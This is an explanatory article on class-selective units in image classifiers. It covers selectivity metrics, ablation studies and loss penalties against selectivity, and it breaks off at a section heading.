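# Training neural networks against class selectivity: effects on accuracy, robustness and learning

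## What is a class-selective unit, and how is selectivity measured?

A unit, or artificial neuron, in a neural network is class-selective when it responds much more strongly to one class of input, such as pictures of cats, than to the others. Networks that classify images develop many such units in ordinary training. Researchers have often treated these units as clues to how a network works, but it is less clear that the networks need them. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested this directly by training networks with an extra term in the loss function that lowers or raises class selectivity, and measuring the effect on performance. Most of the direct experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most use convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition for much of the 2010s.

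### Classifiers, layers and units

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. AlexNet, a network from 2012, is a typical example and is often used to study single units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe its parts in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The first layer slides 96 small filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the picture in steps of four pixels. Each filter produces a number at every position, which is high where the patch of picture matches the filter's pattern, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. Layers that work this way are called convolutional. AlexNet has five, and each after the first applies its filters to the feature maps of the layer before. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each unit receives the whole output of the previous layer.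 The last of these, the output layer, has 1,000 units, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. A softmax step then turns their values into probabilities. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers.

Studies of class selectivity usually treat each feature map in a convolutional layer as one unit and average its activation (the numbers it produces) over all positions in the image. In a fully connected layer, each neuron is a unit.

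Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that make up its filters and connections, to reduce the loss. The loss is a single number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.69 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The training algorithm repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

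A low loss on the training pictures doesn't guarantee that a network will do well on new ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, shuffled some or all of the labels in their training sets, so that networks could get the shuffled pictures right only by memorising them one by one. The networks still reached nearly perfect accuracy on those pictures. The goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on new pictures of the same kind. Researchers estimate it by test accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures that played no part in training. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, Leavitt and Morcos trained on 45,000 pictures, used 5,000 more to pick the best point in each training run, and reported results on a separate test set.

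Regularisation steers training towards some solutions and away from others, usually to try to improve generalisation. It often does this by adding a term to the loss. In weight decay, for example, the added term penalises large weights. A selectivity penalty is a similar term that penalises class selectivity.

### Why selective units attracted attention

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces interest in selective cells in the brain to the 1960s, when the neuroscientists Konorski and Lettvin separately proposed that single cells, or small groups of them, might represent complex things. Lettvin's example was a cell that responds to the image of one's grandmother, so the idea became known as the "grandmother cell". The best-known candidate was found in a patient who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Rey, Ison and colleagues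 (2014) recount in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* that this neuron, in a brain region involved in memory, responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not to 80 other pictures. It was not perfectly exclusive, since it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Researchers still study such cells. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. Some units were single neurons, and others were small clusters of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Of the 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of those 314 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The team could show each patient only a handful of pictures, chosen because they had set off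 responses in an earlier screening, so "exactly one" means one of that small set.

In an artificial network, by contrast, a researcher can record every unit's response to every picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, even though the training labels included only related scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar", not airplanes themselves. When Bau and colleagues applied a single threshold to this unit's response to pick out airplanes in ImageNet, it reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

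Selectivity is appealing because, if units have meanings that a person can name, a list of units and their names starts to look like an explanation of the network. Leavitt and Morcos call this quality of selectivity "extremely alluring", partly as a warning.

### The selectivity index

To study selectivity across thousands of units, one needs a number. Most of the work on selectivity penalties uses the selectivity index (SI), which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. The calculation for one unit goes like this:

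1. Show the network a picture and record the unit's activation, averaged over positions if the unit is a feature map.
2. Average these activations over all pictures of a class. Do this for every class.
3. Find the class with the highest mean, the preferred class, and call its mean $\mu_{max}$.
4. Average the means of all the other classes, and call the result $\mu_{-max}$.

The index is then

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

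A unit with a mean activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an SI of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit with the same mean for every class has an SI of 0, and a unit that is active only for cats has an SI of 1, because $\mu_{-max}$ is zero. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a dead unit, one that never activates, scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero.

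The SI depends only on the ratio of the two means. An SI of 0.5 means that the response to the preferred class is three times the response to the rest, whether the means are 3 and 1 or 300 and 100. At 0.2 the factor is 1.5, and at 0.9 it is 19. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity in ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks named by their number of layers. They found an average SI of 0.22 in ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 in ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Those averages correspond to factors of about 1.6 and 2.1. So the typical unit in an ordinary network responds more strongly to one class than to the rest, but it is far less selective than a grandmother cell.

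The index stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. Most of these networks meet that condition because after each layer they apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Neuroscientists use the same formula to measure how strongly a neuron prefers stripes of one orientation over stripes at right angles to it, but their recordings can be negative. In the data behind *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System*, 1,871 of 26,186 cells had an orientation index above 2 and another 663 had one below 0. The analysis excluded all of these cells.

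*Feature contamination* (2024) uses a version that avoids the problem by taking absolute values in the denominator. It applies this version to two CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with captions. One is a vision transformer, a newer, non-convolutional type of network. This version also compares the preferred class with the mean over all classes, including the preferred one, which lowers the maximum score. With ten classes, a unit active for only one class scores 0.82 instead of 1. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly, especially when there are few classes.

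### Precision and mutual information

An older measure uses only the images that activate a unit most strongly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the top 60 images for each unit and asked paid online workers to name what the images had in common and mark the ones that didn't fit. The unit's precision was the share that did fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and later authors used 75% as the threshold for calling a unit an "object detector".

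Later studies mostly drop the human raters and use the class labels. Precision is then the share of a unit's N most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. If N is 200 and the most common class is "cat", with 74 images, precision is 74/200 = 0.37. (The example comes from Leavitt and Morcos, who misprint the result as 0.34.) The lowest possible value is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

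SI and precision can differ widely for the same unit. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds to ten cat pictures and to nothing else in the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 pictures per class. Every class mean except the one for cats is zero, so the SI is 1, the maximum, even though the unit misses 99% of cats. They compute precision over the 1,000 images with the highest activations. Ten of these are the cats that activate the unit. The other 990 are tied at zero, so they are effectively a random draw from all ten classes and add about 98 more cats. Precision is therefore 0.11, barely above the minimum.

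The index can also be low for a unit that carries class information. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low SI, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.32 bits.

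Four hypothetical units show how much the measures can differ. The examples assume ten classes with 100 images each, with precision measured on the top 100 images and ties split evenly among the classes.

| How the unit responds | SI | Precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally to every picture of one class, silent otherwise | 1 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| To a single picture, silent otherwise | 1 | 0.11 | 0.003 bits |
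| Equally to five classes, silent for the other five | 0.38 | 0.2 | 1 bit |
| At level 10 for the first class, 11 for the second, and so on up to 19 | 0.15 | 1 | 3.32 bits |

The last unit has the lowest SI of the four, yet its activation alone identifies the class of any picture. Real units are much noisier than this, but the two measures can also disagree in practice. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. With it, the feature maps had higher mutual information and substantially lower SI. A fall in SI therefore means that a unit favours its preferred class less, but the unit may still carry just as much information about class, or more.

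SI suits a training penalty mainly because it is differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how small changes in the weights affect it. Precision depends on a ranking of images and provides no useful gradient.

### Do common metrics overstate selectivity?

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) criticized these measures in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*. They compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. They added a much stricter measure to SI and precision, called top-class selectivity. It is the percentage of pictures in one class that activate the unit more than any picture from any other class does, which would be 100% for a true grandmother cell.

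| Mean over units | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision (top 100 images) | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |

By SI, the fully connected layers are full of highly selective units, but by the strict measure they have almost none. One unit in the first fully connected layer shows why the two results differ. Of the 100 pictures that activated it most, 95 showed Monarch butterflies, which is far above the criterion for an object detector. But its most common response to a Monarch butterfly was zero. In the 2020 follow-up, Gale and colleagues set a threshold just below the unit's 60 strongest responses and found that only 59 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures exceeded it. At the lower threshold that best separated butterflies from the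 rest, more than 99% of the pictures that exceeded it showed something else.

That last figure sounds worse than it is because monarch butterflies made up only 0.17% of the pictures. Even a unit that wrongly flagged just 2% of the other pictures would produce over ten false alarms for every butterfly, so almost any single unit would fail this test in a 1,000-class task. The rarity of butterflies doesn't explain the low hit rate at the strict threshold, which is therefore better evidence that "butterfly detector" is the wrong name.

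A second finding is specific to SI. Gale and colleagues recalculated the index for the class that each unit responded to second most strongly, and got almost the same values as for the top class (0.83 against 0.85 in the second fully connected layer). One unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw". This happens because, with 1,000 classes, a unit's mean response to "the others" barely changes when it responds strongly to a few of them. A unit that responds equally to 20 classes and not at all to the remaining 980 has an SI of 0.96. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two and not at all to the rest has an SI of 0.8. So a high SI on ImageNet shows that a unit responds little to most classes, but not that it responds strongly to only one, and raw values aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes.

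Gale and colleagues also built an artificial case where SI is far too low. A unit responds strongly to all classes, but every picture in one class activates it slightly more than any picture in the others. A threshold would separate that class perfectly, but the SI is only 0.06.

They acknowledge that their own strict measure also has problems. AlexNet's output units are each meant to represent one class, yet before the softmax they average only about 5% top-class selectivity. If a unit trained to signal "goldfinch" scores 8%, a low score in a hidden layer is little evidence of whether the unit is useful. In the 2020 paper, they say that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a question of terminology, and suggest that a reasonable standard might be more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They found no hidden unit that qualified as an object detector,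 even among units in two newer networks that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors.

The criticism that an index overstates selectivity matters most for claims about particular units, such as "this one detects butterflies". Experiments that penalize selectivity compare the same index across networks trained on the same data, so a constant bias does less harm. Leavitt and Morcos also checked precision and found that their penalty lowered it along with SI. The two measures diverged only in ResNet20 under a strong reward for selectivity, where many units stopped responding to most pictures, which can raise SI without improving precision. Understating selectivity is a bigger problem for these experiments. A low SI can hide a good deal of class information, so a network with a very low average SI may still have units that carry a lot of information about the class.

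### Classes, features and depth

A class is a label in the task, such as "cat". A feature is any property of the input, such as a vertical edge, the colour blue or a wheel. A unit can be highly selective for a feature but hardly selective for any class. For example, an edge detector responds to edges and not to smooth surfaces, but cats, trucks and ships all have edges, so its class means are nearly equal and its SI is close to zero. Feature and class selectivity are harder to tell apart when a feature belongs mostly to one class, as stripes do to zebras. Gale and colleagues suspect that their butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that Monarchs have more often than other things do.

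Many of the famous selective units respond to features rather than classes. The scene classifier with the airplane unit had no airplane class. The much-cited "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in a network trained only to predict text. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure feature selectivity and don't know whether their results apply to it. Leavitt and Morcos also distinguish class selectivity from selectivity for edge orientation, which they consider much less abstract, and cite evidence that orientation selectivity matters for performance. Results about SI therefore can't show whether networks need units that respond to particular features.

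The balance shifts from simple features towards objects in deeper layers. Rey and colleagues describe a similar shift in the brain, where cells early in the visual pathway respond to the orientation of edges and cells further along respond to things like faces. Zhou and colleagues found a similar order in their networks, with more units for simple elements and colours in the early layers and more for objects and scenes in the later ones. In the scene network of Bau and colleagues, the variety of units for parts of objects peaked two layers before the last convolutional layer, and the variety of units for whole objects peaked in the last one.

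SI generally rises along the same path. Morcos and colleagues saw this in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The AlexNet averages also rise, though mostly in one step, between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Each output unit stands for one class, so a network that classifies well must have class-selective outputs by definition. Leavitt and Morcos therefore left the output layer out of both their penalty and their measurements, and asked only whether the hidden layers need selective units too.

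## What happens when selective units are removed from a trained network?

Before anyone trained networks against class selectivity, researchers tested its importance by ablating units in trained networks. They fixed a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, so that it no longer varied with the image, and measured how much performance fell. If networks need selective units, removing them should hurt performance more than removing other units. Morcos and colleagues ran this test in 2018 and found no such pattern. Later papers confirmed their main result but disagreed about what it means.

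### Removing more and more units

Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Their first experiments ignored selectivity and measured how much each network depended on individual units. They zeroed units in random order and recorded accuracy as more were removed. They removed units from every hidden layer of the MNIST network, but only from the last three layers of the two larger networks.

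As units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Accuracy here was measured on the training pictures, since a network that has memorised shuffled labels can't do well on new ones. The proposed explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's units, because the network must store something extra for each picture instead of using the same few general regularities for many. Removing a random unit is then more likely to damage what the network has stored. The curves didn't always line up exactly with the share of shuffled labels, but adding random noise to all the units had broadly the same result.

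Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the team also trained 200 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10. These had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the pictures and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.)

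Networks that generalise well tend to depend less on single units, but it is still unclear whether selective units matter more than the others.

### Does selectivity predict damage?

Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time from networks trained on true labels and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's SI. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation was close to zero (0.095), and many highly selective units had almost no effect on the loss when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. This correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information also predicted the effect of removal poorly, though those results were slightly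 less consistent.

They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. The first conclusion follows from the correlations, but the second is much more speculative, because a unit whose removal changes little may be redundant. Both rely on the loss averaged over all classes, which can hide effects on individual classes.

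### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing units affected accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point fall in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

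More than half of the units in that layer, like the bed unit, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and the largest drop was 50 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a particular class, that class's accuracy fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten such units lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

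Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as in the earlier work, but more damage to the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right 38% of the time on units from networks not used to train it, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

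The drop for the worst-hit class may be large even if the removed unit has no special role, because any disturbance to a network will hurt some of the 365 classes more than others. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units in a layer.

A layer with two units shows how this works. Call their activations $a$ and $b$. The same information can be written on axes turned by 45 degrees:

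$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Rotating the axes back recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, so the rotation alone changes nothing. Removing a direction means setting its coordinate, here $u$, to zero before rotating back. If $a$ was 4 and $b$ was 0, they become 2 and −2, so this changes both units. Removing unit $a$ would have set it to 0 and left $b$ unchanged. In the experiment, a random rotation mixed all the units in the layer.

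In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit hurt the class it affected most more than removing a random direction did. If the original units had no special role, the damage should have been about the same. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the graphs magnify it a thousandfold. This is good evidence that class information lines up with units more than it would by chance. It doesn't show that units are the best directions to look at, since a well-chosen combination of units could carry more class information than any single unit.

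The two papers largely agree on the facts but differ on whether a unit is important when only a few classes depend on it. The bed unit clearly matters for explaining how a network recognises bedrooms, but the overall result is more relevant to whether a network needs selective units to perform well overall.

### Batch normalisation and dropout

Two standard training techniques change how class information is spread over units. One is dropout, which zeroes a random fraction of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout stops a network from depending on any one unit, but only up to a point, because the network can keep its training loss low by copying the same information to several units.

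Suppose three units carry the same information and the dropout fraction is 0.3. Dropout removes all three together in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of training steps, which is too rare to raise the loss much. But if 80% of the units are removed from the trained network, the chance of losing all three is about 0.8³, or 51%.

The experiments fit this argument, but mainly for networks that had memorised shuffled labels. The MNIST networks, trained with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the fraction used in training. Past that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels, which were about equally robust whichever dropout fraction they had trained with.

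Batch normalisation had a broader effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation. The feature maps in these same networks had lower SI but higher mutual information. This combination is possible because a feature map can carry information about several classes without being highly selective for one. For example, a map that responds strongly to cats, moderately to trucks and weakly to ships helps separate all three, whereas a map that responds only to cats has a higher SI but does not help tell a truck from a ship.

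Morcos and colleagues didn't test why batch normalisation has this effect. One plausible reason is that it gives each feature map a standard mean and spread across a batch of images before ReLU sets negative values to zero. That makes it harder for a map to output zero for most classes, although training can then shift the mean.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in AlexNet. Adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers left accuracy about the same and reduced the damage that removing a single unit did to the class it affected most. Dropping half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer during training reduced that damage much further, but lowered accuracy by 2%. Removing single units from the layer before it then did more damage than in the original network. Discouraging class-specific units in one layer can therefore cause them to form in another.

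### Comparing units within a layer

Selectivity rises with depth, so a ranking of all the units in a network is partly a ranking of layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) showed in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that such a ranking can be misleading. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), ranked the units, and removed them cumulatively from either end of the ranking. They preferred to remove groups because these networks have so many spare units that removing one often has no measurable effect.

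One of their rankings used mutual information, and another used a measure they call Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

$$\max_{y} D_{KL}\left(P(T \mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the unit's activation, reduced to "on" or "off", and $Y$ is the class. The formula measures how much the unit's behaviour on each class differs from its behaviour on all pictures, and takes the largest difference. For a unit that is on for every cat and off for nine other equally common classes, it gives $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits.

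Amjad and colleagues found that within a single layer, removing the more informative or selective units usually did more damage. When they ranked the whole MNIST network at once, the pattern reversed, and removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. Those units were mostly in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer needed. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

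The reversal has exceptions. In the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, removing the least selective units was still worse than removing random ones, and results were less clear for networks with batch normalisation. Pooling across layers also cannot fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues still found negative correlations in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network when they analysed each layer separately. That network was convolutional and used batch normalisation, and they removed its units one at a time, so several differences could explain the disagreement.

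Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, also found negative correlations within layers. They studied AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper convolutional network, and removed the 4,096 units in each of the two fully connected hidden layers one at a time. The table compares their results with the 2018 figures.

| Network and layers | Rank correlation between SI and damage |
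|---|---|
| MNIST network, all hidden layers (Morcos and colleagues) | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10 network, across layers (Morcos and colleagues) | −0.428 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.43 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.09 |
| VGG-19, first fully connected layer (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.32 |
| VGG-19, second fully connected layer (Kanda and colleagues) | −0.10 |

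Each removal had a tiny effect. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the median removal raised the loss by 0.05%, and removing some selective units lowered it. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 units in that layer that had above-median SI and whose removal lowered the overall loss. Removing a unit usually raised the loss for the class it preferred and lowered it for the other classes. That fits the class-by-class results from the Places network.

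Networks that had many units removed at once did best when the surviving units were a mixture of selective and non-selective ones. "Selective" here means having a selectivity index (SI) above the median, which was 0.90 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. One example of a non-selective unit had an SI of 0.71. With 1,000 classes, almost every unit in these layers has a high SI, so the comparison is between high and very high scores.

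Results can also depend on the kind of selectivity. Amjad and colleagues report that Ukita (2018) removed filters that respond to edges of a particular orientation. In the early layers, this reduced accuracy more than removing unselective filters did, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. An edge detector usually has a low SI, so this result is compatible with a weak or negative correlation between SI and importance in early layers.

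### Copies, backups and retraining

Two limitations bias ablation results in opposite directions. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. The next layer adds the two activations, and the network outputs "cat" if the total is above 0.5.

| Removed | Total for a picture of a cat | Does the network recognise the cat? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Yes |
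| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No |

If two units do the same job, removing either one alone may have no visible effect, even if the network can't recognise cats without at least one of them. Testing units one at a time can therefore miss a function that matters.

Now suppose that the network has A but not B, and that the same layer contains units C and D, each active for five of the ten classes, with cats as the only class they share. Removing A destroys the network's ability to recognise cats because it learned to use A rather than C and D together. But a next layer trained without A could recognise cats from C and D, even though each has an SI of only 0.38, because their combined activation is 2 for cats and at most 1 for anything else. Ablation therefore shows what a network depends on after training, but gives little evidence about what it could have learned to do instead.

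Both effects appear in real networks. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained an MNIST network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. This left less room for spare units, and removing a single unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points. Even so, removing certain pairs did more damage than the sum of the two single removals, which suggests that the units in those pairs partly duplicated each other.

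Meyes and colleagues also removed a quarter of the filters from important layers of VGG-19 and trained the rest of the network further. One pass through the training data restored top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses, to within a percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the filters in a layer, they could still restore it to within four points.

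Retraining also helps explain two seemingly conflicting results from language models. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked the neurons in translation networks by how closely each matched some neuron in a separately trained network. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale based on overlap with human translations. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

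Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, instead removed the sentiment neuron. They fed the language model's activations to a simple classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Without the neuron, accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on one standard set of film reviews and fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three other sets. The neuron alone still detected sentiment well, with 88.52% accuracy on the first set, but a classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better.

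The two experiments measured different things. Dalvi and colleagues removed 50 neurons at once and left the rest of the translation network unchanged, while Donnelly and Roegiest removed one neuron and trained a new classifier on the others. A separate test by Dalvi and colleagues shows how much retraining can matter. In that test, a classifier identified parts of speech from the neurons of an English translation network, with 93.5% accuracy when it used all of them.

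| Neurons kept | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The bottom neurons look almost worthless without retraining, but turn out to hold most of the information after it. The large BLEU losses came from removing neurons ranked by their match across networks, which isn't a measure of selectivity. Removing neurons by their importance for identifying parts of speech hurt translation less. So neither paper gives much reason to think that a language model needs its most selective neurons.

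Ablation results also depend on when units are removed and the value at which they are fixed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, setting feature maps to their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero, whereas Amjad and colleagues saw slightly less damage with the mean in a few cases. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the chosen value as a dose and separates doses that keep activations within their normal range from those that push them far outside it.

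### Recent ablation studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between units' SI and the damage caused by ablating them in image classifiers. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) discusses the 2018 dispute, but tests individual weights by their size instead of units by their selectivity. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues came closer in *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), which used ablation to challenge linear probes. These probes are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, and they identify highly selective units as the most important.

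Newer work on other networks does support the idea that class-specific parts matter to their own classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons that an audio model used for both classical music and jazz affected classification more than switching off random neurons. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in a vision transformer, removing components linked to one class hurt performance on that class more than on a randomly chosen other class. Those components were combinations of units, so the result is weaker evidence about single units.

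*UnAct* (2026) makes a network forget a class by weakening selected feature maps. It selects the maps by their activation, and these maps are class-selective. But when the same 512 maps were shared among more classes, the selected ones became less specific, which makes it harder to remove one class without harming others.

Language-model studies from 2026 mostly concern redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing single readable units had a negligible effect on predictions, which it attributes to many units carrying the same feature. It recommends removing the feature's direction, which eliminates the feature from all of those units at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup units by measuring the effect of removing a unit before and after removing the main units. In the two-unit example, removing B has no effect while A is present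 but a large effect once A is gone, so B would score highly as a backup.

Redundancy varies even within one kind of network, so a negligible effect from removing one unit doesn't mean that removing another will also have little effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons linked to the use of "an" before vowels. After almost all the other neurons of the same type in those layers were switched off, removing any one of the six left the model's predictions close to the original, with a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07, where 0 means no change. In another group, which handles copying from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

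## How does a penalty on class selectivity work, and can a network evade it?

Leavitt and Morcos added the average SI of the hidden units to the training loss, so that training lowers selectivity along with classification error. This tests what a network learns when training discourages selective units from the start, which ablation can't show. The test is fair only if a lower SI means the network is less class-selective, but SI can also fall in ways that leave the network's class signals intact.

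### The loss function

The full loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log(\hat{y}_c) \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the ordinary cross-entropy, where $C$ is the number of classes, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's predicted probability for class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the average SI and α is the regularisation scale. When α is negative, the second term penalises selectivity by adding more to the loss as selectivity rises. When α is positive, it rewards selectivity, and when α is zero, only the cross-entropy remains.

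Training proceeds in small steps, each using a minibatch, which is a random sample of the training pictures. At each step, the training algorithm computes every hidden unit's SI from the minibatch alone, averages the SI over the units in each layer, and then averages the results over the layers. In symbols, with $L$ layers and $U_l$ units in layer $l$:

$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}$$

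The penalty averages selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that every layer has the same weight. A plain average over all units would mostly reflect the deepest layers, which usually have more units. Averaging by layer makes each unit count for more in a narrow layer. In ResNet18, whose hidden layers have between 64 and 512 feature maps, a unit in the narrowest layers has eight times the weight of one in the widest. The penalty does not apply to the output layer.

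The size of α determines how much classification performance is sacrificed during training to lower selectivity. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty with α = −1 lowered the average SI from 0.35 to 0.22, which reduces the loss by 0.13. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.57 on every picture would reduce the loss by about the same amount. At α = −10, the same fall in SI would reduce the loss by ten times as much.

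The penalty lowers SI, and stronger penalties lower it further. For each average SI, the last column of the table gives the ratio for a single unit with that SI.

| Network and dataset | α | Average SI on the test set | Preferred-class response relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 times |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times |
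| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.6 times |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | −1 | 0.07 | 1.15 times |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | −30 | 0.003 | 1.006 times |

Values of α are hard to compare between studies. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* uses the same basic term on ResNet-50, but groups the layers into modules and averages within each module, then across modules. Its main experiments also leave the last module out of the penalty. So an α of −20 there doesn't penalize each unit's selectivity 20 times as strongly as an α of −1 in the earlier experiments.

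### Which responses change

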